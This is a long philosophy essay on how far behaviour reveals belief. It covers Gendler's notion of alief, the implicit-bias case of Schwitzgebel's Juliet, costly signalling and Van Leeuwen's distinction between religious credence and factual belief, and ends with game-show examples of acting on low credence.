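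She answers that they believe the walkway will hold, since nobody would willingly step onto such a high platform with even the slightest doubt about it. That last claim is too strong, because people jump out of aeroplanes knowing that parachutes occasionally fail. But stepping out is still good evidence of belief. Suppose that 80% of the people who believe the glass is safe walk out on it, compared with 5% of those who don't. Suppose also that, among those who walk out, 50% of believers and 90% of non-believers tremble. Then 40% of all believers walk out trembling, compared with 4.5% of all non-believers, a likelihood ratio of about 8.9. An observer who was 50% confident that a visitor believed the glass was safe should become about 90% confident after seeing the visitor walk out trembling.

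The visitor's choice to walk out and her trembling support opposite conclusions about whether she trusts the glass. In this invented example, people who trust the glass are 16 times as likely to walk out as people who don't. Among those who walk out, 50% of the people who trust the glass tremble, compared with 90% of those who don't, a likelihood ratio of about 0.56. Trembling is only weak evidence against belief because the drop also frightens many people who trust the glass.

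### What an alief is

Gendler calls the state behind the trembling an alief. A typical alief has three linked parts: a representation (here, the look of a cliff edge), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to act (the muscles prepare to step back). The third part is only a readiness, so the visitor can have the alief and keep walking. Something she sees or thinks about sets off all three parts together, because her own experience or that of her ancestors has linked them. She may not notice the alief. Gendler thinks other animals have aliefs too. In a 2007 draft of the paper, Gendler wrote that an alief activates behaviour directly, without having to combine with a desire.

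Gendler introduces the new term because the familiar explanations don't fit. The visitor isn't trying to fool anyone. She isn't deceiving herself, as Androvna may be, since she readily says that the glass is safe. She isn't in doubt either. Gendler compares her to a man who shrieks at a horror film when a green slime seems to come towards him. He isn't relieved afterwards that the slime stayed on the screen, as he would be if he had doubted that it would.

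Forgetting doesn't explain these cases any better. Gendler once flew to a meeting in Baltimore and left her wallet at home in New Haven. A friend lent her some cash. While Gendler was explaining how much she needed it without her wallet, she was searching her bag for the wallet to put the cash in.

### The sugar labelled "not poison"

Gendler argues that the visitor trembles because of an alief rather than because she imagines falling. Gendler's best evidence comes from experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. In the first, people watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which as sodium cyanide. They were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle labeled cyanide, though they knew this was foolish.

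In a 1990 follow-up by Rozin and his colleagues, the experimenter poured sugar from a shop packet into two brown bottles, and the participant again decided where to put the labels. One label said "sucrose, table sugar". The other said "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and had a skull and crossbones with the word "not" in front of it. The experimenter then stirred half a spoonful from each bottle into a separate cup of red fruit drink. People were still reluctant to drink from the cup with the "not poison" sugar, though less so than in the earlier experiment.

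These people didn't believe that the bottle contained cyanide, and the label prompted them to imagine that it didn't. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" and the picture of a skull set off their reluctance, regardless of the label's other words. A person can know that "not poison" and "safe to consume" apply to the same substances, keep this firmly in mind, and still react differently to the two phrases. By contrast, Gendler thinks that someone who fully recognises that two descriptions mean the same thing, and imagines one, thereby imagines the other.

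Someone who explains the reaction by imagination could reply that people often picture a thing in order to deny it, as when they try not to think of an elephant. Gendler doubts that a thought the person has rejected throughout could control the person's hand. Her explanation is simpler, but the experiment doesn't rule out imagination.

Participants also had nothing to lose by avoiding the "not poison" cup. The other cup held the same drink, so a slight distaste was enough to decide their choice. If the "sucrose" cup had cost five dollars and the "not poison" cup had been free, many would probably have overcome their reluctance. Anyone who paid would have given an observer a better reason to wonder what they believed.

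### Is alief one state or three?

One objection is that alief is only a combination of familiar states. The visitor thinks of a cliff, feels afraid and gets ready to retreat. Psychologists already have names for each of these states, so they may not need another for the combination.

Gendler replies that needing three words to describe a state doesn't show that the state has three more basic ingredients, because the combination might come first. She suggests that an infant has something like "Mama, warmth and comfort, purse lips to drink" before it can separate how things are from how it feels about them or what it wants to do. Belief, desire and imagination would then develop out of such combinations.

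The reply shows that the objection is inconclusive, but not that alief is a single state. Gendler also allows that some aliefs may lack an obvious feeling or any clear preparation for movement, and if the parts can occur separately, "bundle" seems a fair description. An observer on the walkway can leave this open, because the trembling is poor evidence that the visitor expects the glass to break, whether it comes from one state or three.

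### Do beliefs follow the evidence?

Gendler's main reason for denying that the fearful state is a belief, given in a companion paper that Marley-Payne quotes, is that beliefs are supposed to change at once when a person's overall evidence changes. The visitor would immediately stop saying that the glass was safe if she learned it had cracked, but an engineer's report that it was safe wouldn't stop her trembling.

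Marley-Payne replies that this standard is either too strict or too weak to separate the two states. If a belief had to respond to all the evidence, or respond immediately, many ordinary judgments wouldn't count as beliefs. A teenager may accept advice about the job market from his friends but ignore the same advice from his parents. A student may read a valid proof several times before she accepts that there are different sizes of infinity. If a belief only has to respond to some evidence, the visitor's fear may count as one too, because she might stop trembling after she jumps up and down and sees that nothing gives way.

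Grace Helton proposes a more moderate standard in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, on which a believer must be able to revise the belief in response to strong contrary evidence, even if she doesn't do so. Helton argues that rationality obliges people to revise their beliefs given such evidence, and that people can have an obligation only if they are able to meet it. On this view, people can hold beliefs very stubbornly, but a fear that no evidence could remove isn't a belief.

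Racial bias is a harder case, because some evidence suggests that it can change. Marley-Payne cites a 2001 study by Nilanjana Dasgupta and Anthony Greenwald, in which exposure to admired black people and disliked white people reduced implicit bias. In a 2008 study by Natalie Shook and Russell Fazio, white students who shared a room with a black student became less biased over time. Marley-Payne takes these results to suggest that biases respond to evidence.

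But a hand-picked set of admirable and unpleasant people is very poor evidence about whole populations, and a roommate is only one person. If someone's expectations change after such slight evidence but not after she reads the whole research literature, they seem to depend more on what she has recently seen than on what the evidence supports. The two studies may therefore support Gendler's view more than they undermine it.

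### Reflexes, habits and choices

The philosopher H. H. Price described a man who steps off the pavement into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but goes under it without a qualm when he is about to miss a train. Price called the man's attitude a half-belief, which a person drops when circumstances change. Gendler doubts that her own fear of crossing a glass bridge would disappear so easily. If her train left from the far side, she might not manage to cross without closing her eyes. If her child were in danger there, she thinks she would cross with her eyes open but still shudder.

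So whether the man avoids ladders depends on how much trouble it causes him, unlike the visitor's shudder in Gendler's example. An observer who infers belief from conduct needs to know which kind of behaviour they are watching. The visitor's trembling is a reflex in the everyday sense, since she can't stop it by deciding to, whatever reward someone offers her. The man avoids the ladder deliberately and accepts that his shoes will get muddy.

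Habits are easier to misread. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. The next morning he drives towards it anyway and remembers the email when he sees the bridge. The day after that, he does it again. If the detour takes twenty minutes, he has lost forty minutes in two days by acting as if the bridge were open. But he never agreed to that loss, because he wasn't thinking of the closure when he set out. A loss is evidence of what someone believes only if they expected it, or at least knew they were risking it.

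An observer can often tell these kinds of behaviour apart by reminding the person of the facts or by raising the price.

| Behaviour | After a reminder | If the price goes up |
|---|---|---|
| Trembling on the glass | Continues | Continues |
| Driving towards the closed bridge | Stops, at least for that trip | Continues until he notices |
| Avoiding the ladder | Continues | Stops |

A person with a phobia may be harder to classify. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, compares the nervous visitor with Fiona, who is terrified of heights. Fiona sincerely says that the walkway is safe and would bet on it, but otherwise she behaves as if her life were in danger. Albahari holds that beliefs guide what people do, while aliefs only prepare them to react and affect how they do it. The nervous visitor's alief makes her steps unsteady, but her belief still guides where she goes. Fiona, however,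 wants to get off. Albahari argues that Fiona acts and feels just as she would if she believed that the walkway was dangerous, and concludes that she believes both that it is safe and that it isn't.

Fiona could also want to leave because terror is extremely unpleasant, even if she doesn't expect to fall. Albahari accepts this explanation for people who leave a frightening film. To find out, an observer could ask whether she would cross with her eyes shut, or let her children run out on the glass while she waited on the rim. Closing her eyes wouldn't make the glass stronger. If she would do either fairly calmly, she probably believes only that the walkway will hold.

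### Juliet

Schwitzgebel agrees with Gendler that a man who trembles on a glass walkway believes it will support him, because the man's reactions depart from that belief in only one narrow way. Juliet, the person in Schwitzgebel's own example, departs from what she says in many ways.

Juliet is a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality convincing, and defends it sincerely and often. But when she looks round the room on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a clever comment than when a white or Asian student does, though black students make such comments just as often. Her expectations affect how she grades essays and leads discussions. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence before she believes a black applicant is intelligent.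 She may know all this about herself and try to correct it, sometimes by being so generous that she is patronising.

Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman would say that Juliet believes what she judges, and that something other than belief, such as alief or habit, produces her contrary reactions. Zimmerman points out that people don't respond to absent-minded mistakes as they do to false beliefs. Nobody would call Ben ignorant, or try to prove to him that the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel replies that people's responses to Juliet are mixed, since they can praise her grasp of the research and also criticise what she assumes about her students.

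David Hunter holds that people can have beliefs they judge to be false, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish that she didn't. On this view, Juliet has the racist belief but disowns it. This explains her behaviour in class, but hardly anyone would say "I believe that black people are less intelligent, and that belief is false." Schwitzgebel also objects that someone who disowns a claim doesn't fully believe it, since a full believer would defend it and draw conclusions from it.

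Albahari thinks that Juliet, like Fiona, has both beliefs, and Brie Gertler seems to take a similar view. Representationalism allows for this, but Schwitzgebel finds the claim confusing unless someone also explains in which respects she acts on each belief. He thinks that after that explanation, saying she believes both adds no information.

Darrell Rowbottom suggests instead that her credence changes with her situation, being high in a debate and lower in front of a new class. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither. She could also show both attitudes in the same situation, by undervaluing a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom defends the view against recent criticisms and describes two ways such shifts might happen.

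Schwitzgebel himself argues that Juliet, like Nancy and DS, is in between believing and not believing, because she has only some of a believer's dispositions. He compares her to a computer that is reliable except just after a print job. People can call it stable if they want to play games on it, or unstable if they need to print a dissertation, but to describe it carefully they have to say when it crashes.

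In *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, Tumulty (2014) also prefers this answer. Tumulty imagines a new minority student asking an older student whether Juliet is one of those professors who think the white kids are smarter. The older student can reasonably say yes, because the new student wants to know what Juliet's classes are like. Someone choosing a speaker for a debate on equality could just as reasonably say that Juliet believes in equality.

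### The case for counting conduct

In his later work, Schwitzgebel argues on practical grounds that belief should require more than endorsement. He thinks that the ordinary use of "believe" doesn't settle cases like Juliet's, so philosophers have to choose how to use the word, and can ask which use would do the most good. "Belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, and he wants to reserve it for what he thinks matters most, which is how people generally act, react and think. What they endorse on reflection can be called "judgment".

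He gives three reasons. The first is that the choice expresses what philosophers value. If we call Juliet a believer in equality without qualification, we tell her that she already has the attitude that matters most, and he doesn't want to excuse her so easily. The second is that philosophers study belief to understand thought and action in general, and they would be studying something much narrower if belief were only endorsement. The third is about self-examination. If conduct matters as well as endorsement, Juliet can't find out whether she believes in equality just by asking herself whether it seems true, and also has to look at the grades she gives.

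Schwitzgebel admits that this way of speaking has drawbacks. When people say what they believe, they usually mean what they would endorse, and it would be tedious if they had to review their conduct first. Someone like Juliet might also take offence and become less willing to change. He thinks the research on how best to confront prejudice is too mixed to show whether that would happen.

Schwitzgebel also allows that weak-willed people can believe they ought to do something they rarely do, although his view might seem to rule this out. Replying to a reader of his blog post *Against Intellectualism about Belief* (2021), he says they can believe it if they feel guilty, make serious plans to resist temptation and ask friends for help. Juliet's efforts to correct her grading should therefore also count to some extent toward her believing what she says.

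These are good reasons for Juliet to check the grades she gives, but weaker reasons for deciding what "belief" means, because she could check them just as carefully if she called the problem bias. Schwitzgebel calls his dispute with the endorsement account partly terminological.

### The case for endorsement

The best argument for the endorsement account concerns how we explain behavior. Albahari asks why a visitor with no fear of heights says that the walkway is safe, bets that it is, and draws conclusions from that claim. The natural answer is that he believes it. Fiona does the same things, so it would be inconsistent to explain her behavior differently just because she is also terrified.

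The same reasoning applies to Juliet. She would bet that a well-designed study of race and intelligence would find equality, reject an argument that assumed the opposite, and be shocked to hear a colleague assert it. All this is hard to explain unless she believes in equality. Her struggle against her first impressions of her students is even harder to explain without that belief. She treats those impressions as mistakes, which makes sense if she believes they are false. Schwitzgebel can say that her judgment explains the struggle, but a judgment that lasts for years, guides her reasoning and changes her behavior is very close to what most people mean by a belief.

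Schwitzgebel's better reply is that Juliet makes judgments on both sides. When she gives a black student's essay a B, she has read it, thought about it and concluded that it deserves a B, and she would say so if the student asked. The endorsement account therefore has to count this conclusion as one of her beliefs. She may have dozens of such beliefs about particular students. Each seems reasonable to her, but they would be very unlikely to all be true if her general belief were true and her students were as good as Schwitzgebel describes. Alief may explain how she arrived at a grade, but the grade is still a considered judgment, unlike trembling.

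It would help to know how Juliet responds when someone shows her the pattern. Suppose a colleague regrades a hundred essays she graded, with the names removed, and finds that she gave black students four points less, on average, for work of the same quality. If she says she must have graded unfairly and changes the marks, she has revised her particular judgments to fit her general belief. If she insists every time that the colleague missed real weaknesses in the black students' essays, her belief in equality no longer affects what she thinks about any actual person. On the endorsement account, she would still count as a believer as long as she sincerely repeated the general claim, which seems wrong here. But Schwitzgebel's description, in which Juliet may know about her bias and try to reform, fits the first reaction better. For that Juliet, the endorsement account seems at least as good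 as the in-between view.

### Does Juliet's conduct cost her anything?

Juliet's biased grading requires no sacrifice from her. Her students get the lower marks, and a B takes no more effort to write than an A. In Tumulty's version, Juliet works harder to find a good idea behind a white student's muddled prose. She gives up sooner on a black student's, which saves her time. People who cite her grading as evidence against what she says therefore can't appeal to the rule that conduct counts for more than words when it requires a sacrifice.

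On the hiring committee, she may pass over the best applicant for office manager because he is black, and then have to work with someone less capable. But she doesn't know she is making this sacrifice, just as Ben doesn't know he is wasting his morning, so her choice doesn't show what she would be willing to give up.

Her grading can still be good evidence even if it requires no sacrifice from her. People who expect the same of all their students seldom give one group lower marks for equal work year after year, so the pattern is much more likely if she expects less of that group than if she doesn't. But it doesn't settle whether those lower expectations amount to a belief that the races differ in intelligence.

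Her efforts to support equality don't clearly involve a sacrifice either. In Tumulty's version, she works with a diversity training group, which takes time but may also earn her colleagues' approval at a liberal university. A professor who privately doubted equality could have the same motive to join. It would be stronger evidence of her belief if she spent several evenings each term removing names from essays before grading them, and told nobody.

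A deliberate choice that costs Juliet money could also count against her. Suppose she wants a mathematics tutor for her daughter and finds two with the same qualifications and results. One is black, and the other is white and charges $20 an hour more, or $800 more for a forty-hour course. If Juliet compares their records and still hires the white tutor, an observer has a much better reason to doubt what she says about equality than her grading provides, unless she has some other reason, such as a friendship with the tutor's family. If she hires the black tutor but briefly worries before the first lesson, she is more like the visitor who trembles and walks on.

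## The worshipper who makes sacrifices for a creed

Juliet loses nothing by grading with bias, and she doesn't notice what she loses by making a biased hiring decision. Religious people often know to the dollar what their practice costs. Suppose Hannah earns $50,000 a year and gives $5,000 to her church. She fasts until sunset on Fridays, and she says that God hears her prayers. If people seldom make sacrifices for what they don't believe, her giving and fasting should be good evidence that she believes God hears her.

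But people can practise a religion without settled opinions about its doctrines. An essay in The Immanent Frame describes asking people in Tokyo in 2018 whether they believed in the existence of kami, the gods or spirits of Japanese shrines. One of the most common answers, even from people who routinely visited shrines, was that they didn't know and had never really thought about it. Visiting a shrine takes little time or money, so their answers are imperfect evidence about Hannah. Still, an observer can't assume from the practice that the belief came first.

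### Learning from people who act on their words

In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that people pay special attention to this kind of conduct when deciding what to believe. People learn most of what they know from others, and language makes it easy to mislead them. A man who says that blue mushrooms are safe to eat may believe it or may want to poison a rival. If he eats one himself, the listener can be much more confident that he believes it. Henrich used the term "credibility-enhancing displays" for acts that a person would be unlikely to perform without believing what he or she says. He argued that learners evolved to look for these displays, and so adopt a belief more readily when the people who profess it also act on it.

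A display of this kind doesn't have to be a sacrifice. The man gives up nothing by eating the mushroom if he thinks it is safe, and would expect harm only if he were lying. Eating it is convincing because a non-believer would hardly ever do it, which is also what gives an act a high likelihood ratio.

Henrich applied the idea to fasting, vows of celibacy and martyrdom. Children can't observe whether God exists, but they can see whether the adults who talk about God make sacrifices for him. Children who are persuaded by these sacrifices may grow up to make similar ones and persuade the next generation.

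Will Gervais, Maxine Najle and Nava Caluori tested part of this in 2021 with a nationally representative survey of 1,417 Americans. They measured how much religious commitment participants had seen in the behaviour of people around them while growing up. Participants who had seen less were more likely to be non-believers. Seeing less commitment predicted disbelief more strongly (standardised coefficient 0.28) than a reflective thinking style did (0.13) or a weaker grasp of other people's minds (0.05).

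The survey relied on memory, and atheists may remember their parents as less devout than they were. Devout parents also influence their children in other ways, such as choosing their schools and friends. Even if Henrich's mechanism works as he describes, the survey is evidence that displays persuade the people who see them. It doesn't show that the people who perform them believe the doctrine. Hannah's son may conclude from her fasting that God is real, even if she fasts for reasons other than belief.

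Eating a mushroom is unusually clear evidence that someone believes it is safe, because it is hard to think of a reason to eat something one believes to be poisonous. A donation to a church is less clear evidence of belief in its creed, since people may give for many other reasons.

### What the sacrifice buys

Hannah's church may find her a job, bring her meals when she is ill and introduce her to people who trust her because she belongs. These benefits would also attract free-riders, who take help and give none in return. The anthropologist William Irons proposed that religious practice helps solve this problem because it is a hard-to-fake sign of commitment to the group. Sosis (2003) developed the idea in *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, which is about how demanding a ritual has to be to keep free-riders out.

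Suppose that membership in a church is worth $12,000 a year to someone who intends to stay and contribute, and $4,000 to someone who plans to collect some help and leave. Both will join if the church asks for $2,000, and neither will if it asks for $15,000. At $5,000, only the person who intends to stay gains by joining, so other members can infer that they can rely on anyone who pays. The calculation is the same whether or not either person believes that God hears prayers.

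This account of religious sacrifice, called costly signalling, has difficulty explaining rituals that people perform alone, since nobody can receive the signal. Sosis uses his model to suggest why groups may require them anyway. One possibility is that private practice changes the person who does it. If praying at home makes Hannah more devoted, she will find the public demands easier to meet than a free-rider who skips the private prayers. Private practice might then cause belief as well as express it.

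Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the signalling account on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 religious and 53 secular. A commune can survive only if its members do their share of the common work, so survival is a rough measure of cooperation. Sosis and Bressler used historical records to find what each commune required of its members, such as giving up alcohol or cutting off contact with outsiders. The religious communes made more than twice as many costly demands as the secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more tended to last longer, but the number of demands made no significant difference among the secular communes.

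The finding for religious communes fits what signalling theory predicts, but it is much more direct evidence of members' commitment to the group than of their belief in its doctrine. A member who privately doubted the founder's visions but loved the place and its people would bring in the harvest as reliably as a believer. The data included no measure of what individual members believed. Communes that last also have more time to add rules, so their longevity may partly explain why they have more of them.

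However, signalling alone doesn't easily explain the result for secular communes, because giving up alcohol is just as unpleasant there and should deter free-riders just as well. Perhaps members resent the rule less when they think it comes from God than when they think it comes from a committee. If so, belief in the doctrine helps to explain why the demands worked, and the study is some indirect evidence that the religious members believed it.

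A later study casts doubt on whether religion itself prolongs the life of a commune. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) point out that earlier research typically compared survival with one factor at a time, and they consider several factors together for 454 modern American communes. Religion had no significant direct effect on survival, while a commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land did. They didn't test the effect of demanding more from members, so their result doesn't directly contradict the signalling account.

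### Van Leeuwen's two attitudes

Signalling explains what Hannah may gain from her sacrifices, but it doesn't say what is in her mind when she makes them. She may be entirely sincere and never think about the benefits. Van Leeuwen, whose work on imagination and action bears on self-deception, has a proposal about this. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that the word "belief" covers two different attitudes, as "jade" covers two different minerals. One is factual belief, such as the belief that there are almonds in the cupboard. He calls the other "religious credence". (This has nothing to do with credence in the sense of a degree of belief.)

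Factual beliefs guide action in every setting where they are relevant. Even an actor playing a ghost remembers where the trapdoor is. They also supply the background for other thinking, including imagination, and they disappear involuntarily when contrary evidence turns up. Van Leeuwen argues that typical religious credences do none of these things reliably:

- Rita Astuti and Paul Harris asked Vezo people in Madagascar what the dead can still do. They were more likely to say that a dead person could think or feel after a story about ritual than after a plain description of a corpse.
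- The Itza' of Guatemala say that some people turn into animals, but they don't worry that their pork might be a person.
- People stopped believing in the "Y2K" computer collapse when nothing much happened on 1 January 2000, but doomsday groups have survived the failure of their prophecies.
- In a study of people leaving cults, a conflict of values, such as the discovery that the guru had behaved immorally, set off the final stage of doubt in 71% of cases.

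The evidence is uneven. Van Leeuwen also cites a 2012 finding that people report less religious belief after analytic tasks, or even after seeing a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker*. A 2017 direct replication of the *Thinker* experiment, with a much larger sample, found no such effect.

Religious credence also has features of its own. People who act on it feel that they are doing right, they elaborate on it freely, and they let special authorities, such as priests, decide what it includes. It is also part of who they are. These features explain how it can motivate sacrifice without being factual belief. Hannah fasts because fasting is good and because she is a member of her church, and both reasons can be strong. Van Leeuwen's *Do religious “beliefs” respond to evidence?* makes resistance to evidence part of the same explanation, since other members could hardly rely on an allegiance that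 a new fact might end.

If this is right, an observer can't easily find out which attitude Hannah has by questioning her. Asking whether she really believes tests her identity, and that is one of the settings in which religious credence becomes active. Van Leeuwen compares such questioning to opening a refrigerator to see whether the light is always on.

### The case for ordinary belief

Many philosophers and scientists think that religious people simply believe their doctrines. Ryan (2024), for example, holds that religious beliefs are a kind of standard belief. Neil Levy, in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, replies to Van Leeuwen that supernatural beliefs often do guide behaviour across contexts, and that factual beliefs also fail to guide people in some contexts. Ben, who twice drove towards a bridge he knew to be closed, is a secular example of such a failure. Levy (2017) attributes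 the lapses to how easily the mind processes a claim, which depends partly on how hard the claim is to imagine. A God who is everywhere at once is hard to imagine, but so are many claims in science. *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, Van Leeuwen's reply to Levy, defends the distinction between the two attitudes.

A doctrine's content can also explain conduct that looks like disbelief. *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* argues that this happens in many cases, though far from all. Van Leeuwen describes a questionnaire by Justin Barrett on what people would pray for. Of 70 participants, 57 said they would ask God to intervene in someone's mind and 49 in someone's body, but only two would ask for something that broke the regularities of physics, such as plugging a leak in a boat. Van Leeuwen suggests that people may be avoiding prayers whose failure would be obvious.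 Since a prayer takes only a few seconds, not praying is stronger evidence of disbelief than not making a sacrifice would be. But the participants may believe that God prefers to work through minds and bodies.

Weak belief explains other cases. Schwitzgebel's review of Van Leeuwen's *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023), in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses a member of the Vineyard Christian movement who got a shock from a coffeemaker. This person called the shock a demonic attack when in religious company, but also repaired the machine. Other believers pray for healing and then see a doctor. Such behaviour is good evidence against complete certainty, but almost no evidence against a confidence of, say, 75%. A one-in-four chance that prayer won't heal is an excellent reason to see a doctor, just as a modest chance of dying was a good enough reason for Androvna to make a will.

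Schwitzgebel's review also asks why people feel a need to reconcile their religion with science. People can imagine that the Earth is young while believing that it is old, and the mismatch doesn't bother them. If religious credence were similarly separate from factual belief, creationists could accept the geology and keep the creed. Schwitzgebel expects most of them to reject the geology instead, which would suggest that they have one opinion about the Earth's age rather than two attitudes to it. He acknowledges that this is a conjecture, which researchers could test.

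Van Leeuwen's own example of a creationist shows that years of effort can mislead an observer about what someone believes. Marcus Ross earned a doctorate in geoscience with a thesis on marine reptiles that died out 65 million years ago, while professing that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old. Someone judging him by his work would conclude that he believed in an ancient Earth. Van Leeuwen takes the case to show that Ross's religious credences didn't govern his scientific hypotheses. But Ross may have accepted the standard dates only as premises for the thesis, without believing them, which would leave open whether his creationism was a factual belief.

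Van Leeuwen allows that some people factually believe parts of their religion, and Schwitzgebel thinks that others fit the description of religious credence well. Schwitzgebel gives the example of someone who says at a Passover meal that God spared the firstborn, but readily admits elsewhere that it never happened. He also points out that Van Leeuwen has no systematic evidence of how common each kind of believer is. For a person like Hannah, ordinary belief with some doubt seems the simpler explanation until an observer finds a setting in which she ignores the doctrine altogether.

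### People who die for a doctrine

Van Leeuwen argues that martyrdom supports his distinction, although people who die for a doctrine may seem obviously to believe it. He says that if he had to choose between dying and denying that leaves grow on plants, he would deny it at once. He concludes that an attitude people will die rather than disown must differ in some way from his belief about leaves.

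The answer isn't convincing, because people expect different consequences from the two denials. A martyr may think that God punishes those who deny him and rewards those who refuse to, but no one expects to be punished in the next life for lying about leaves. So ordinary belief in the doctrine would be enough to make someone refuse to deny it, without any second kind of attitude.

Martyrdom doesn't prove belief either. Soldiers die for their comrades, and atheists have died for political causes, without expecting any reward after death. A religious person who refused to recant could be acting from the same loyalty to fellow worshippers. Death is the greatest sacrifice anyone can make, but how often loyal non-believers would make it still limits the likelihood ratio.

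Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne argue that the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did believe that paradise awaited them, pointing out that the men shaved and doused themselves with flower water just before the attacks. This may be better evidence of belief than the attack itself, even though the perfume cost almost nothing. Hatred or loyalty could lead a man to kill and die, but neither gives him much reason to prepare himself for the women of paradise. However, the men could also have performed these preparations as a ritual for its own sake, and Van Leeuwen, in *Beyond Fakers and Fanatics*, calls Boudry and Coyne's portrait of the hijackers naive in some respects.

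His main reply is that if ordinary believers had the same beliefs as the hijackers, there should be far more attacks. He estimates that about 400 million men believe the Qur'an should be read literally, based on surveys in which at least half of Muslims said so. If even 5% of these men believed that dying in jihad would earn them paradise, there would be 20 million potential martyrs. Yet there were 545 suicide attacks worldwide in 2014, the worst year on record.

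This argument, "if you really believed it, you would have done it", is weak because people's actions also depend on their other beliefs and desires. Most people who believed in a martyr's reward would still not carry out a suicide attack. They may think that their religion forbids killing civilians, love their families, or hope to reach paradise less violently. The figures refute the view that every devout person is a fanatic at heart. In *I’m a philosopher! I haz a paper with Maarten Boudry*, Coyne (2015) denies that he and Boudry divide believers into fakers and fanatics.

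### What else the money could have bought

Non-believers can also have good reasons to keep up a religious practice. Daniel Dennett and Linda LaScola interviewed members of the clergy who had stopped believing in God but kept their posts, which gave them an income and a place in their community. They had devoted years to the church, but by then they had more to lose by leaving than by staying.

An observer of Hannah has to separate her belief in the doctrine from her commitment to the congregation. The invented figures below show how likely four kinds of people are to tithe openly and to keep the Friday fast while travelling alone on business.

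| | Tithes openly | Fasts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Believes, committed to the congregation | 60% | 40% |
| Believes, not committed | 10% | 16% |
| Doesn't believe, committed | 50% | 6% |
| Doesn't believe, not committed | 2% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio for belief | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Likelihood ratio for commitment | 9.2 | 2.7 |

The ratios are calculated as if the four kinds of people were equally common. On average, 35% of believers and 26% of non-believers tithe, so tithing is only weak evidence that Hannah believes. But 55% of committed people tithe, compared with 6% of uncommitted people, so it is strong evidence that she is loyal to her church. Fasting is a smaller sacrifice than tithing but better evidence of belief, because a person who only wants to belong gains almost nothing from going hungry in a hotel room.

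In real congregations, commitment and belief usually go together. Suppose that half of all people are committed, and that 80% of committed people believe the doctrine, compared with 20% of the uncommitted. Then 50% of believers tithe and 11.6% of non-believers do, a ratio of 4.3. Tithing is now fairly good evidence of belief, but mostly because it is a sign of commitment, and committed people tend to believe. Among committed people, 60% of believers and 50% of non-believers tithe, a ratio of only 1.2, so an observer who already knows that Hannah is devoted to her church would learn very little about her beliefs from her tithing.

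Private sacrifices don't rule out every alternative explanation. Hannah may fast alone from habit, because she promised her mother, or because she likes to see herself as someone who keeps her word. Van Leeuwen could also say that the fast expresses religious credence, since people keep their identity when they are alone. To distinguish religious credence from factual belief, an observer needs to see a choice outside worship that makes sense only if the doctrine is literally true.

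In 2011, the economists Ned Augenblick, Jesse Cunha, Ernesto Dal Bó and Justin Rao studied followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping, who expected the Rapture, in which God would take up the saved, on 21 May of that year. Shortly before that date, the economists offered some of the followers a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum, up to $500, in four weeks. Nearly all of them preferred the $5. Seventh-day Adventists, who expect Christ to return but set no date, were willing to wait for much smaller sums. A follower who cared only about expected gain, and could use the later payment only if the prophecy failed, would choose $5 over $500 only if he or she was at least 99% sure of the prophecy.

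These choices are hard to explain as sacrifices made for membership, and they fit ordinary belief well. But the followers knew that outsiders were asking about their prophecy, so the offer also tested their identity, and passing that test may have been worth $500 to them. It would help to know what they did with their money when no one was asking. Someone who quietly let a pension lapse that spring would have given stronger evidence of belief than someone who turned down the $500. Paying for a year's car insurance in April would be only weak evidence of doubt, because a driver who was 90% sure the world was about to end could still want insurance in case it didn't.

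## The contestant who is paid for the right answer

Unlike the offer made to Camping's followers, a quiz rewards a contestant for giving the answer the judges have on file, and she usually loses nothing by trying. Armendt (2018), in *Deliberation and Pragmatic Belief*, imagines a professor whose student asks where in Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" an example about yellow toadstools appears. The professor says it is in the last section. Soon afterwards a radio quiz offers her an overseas trip for answering the same question, and she begins to wonder whether the example came earlier.

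Armendt uses the story to ask whether the strength of a belief can depend on what is at stake. A listener who hears only the broadcast can't tell how sure the professor is, because "the last section" is her best answer whether she is 95% sure of it or 40% sure and thinks every other section less likely. Even if she is too unsure to accept a bet, she has no reason to turn down a free chance at a holiday.

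### Choosing a door

Even a contestant who gives up money to play may not believe her answer. In an invented example, Dana has won $5,000 on a game show. She can keep it, or give it up to open one of four doors, one of which hides a $20,000 car. She thinks she heard a noise behind door B, so her credence that the car is there is 0.28, and her credence for each of the other doors is 0.24. If she cares only about her expected winnings, she should give up the $5,000 and open door B, because that is worth 0.28 × $20,000, or $5,600, while opening any other door is worth only $4,800.

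Dana's willingness to give up $5,000 for door B doesn't show that she believes the car is there. She thinks there is a 72% chance that it isn't, and at even odds she would bet against her own door. Her choice shows only that she considers B the most likely door and that her credence in it is at least a quarter. With more options, a contestant's credence in the answer she chooses can be even lower. The most likely of ten answers may have a credence barely above 10%, while the more likely answer to a true-or-false question has at least 50%.

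Some philosophers would say that Dana does believe the car is behind B. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argue that belief requires much less confidence than most of their colleagues assume, and Ben Holguín connects what people think with their best guesses. Ordinary speech somewhat supports them, since Dana would naturally say "I think it's B." But if that is enough for belief, an observer who knows what she believes can predict little about what else she will do. For example, she wouldn't sell her old car before the door opened.

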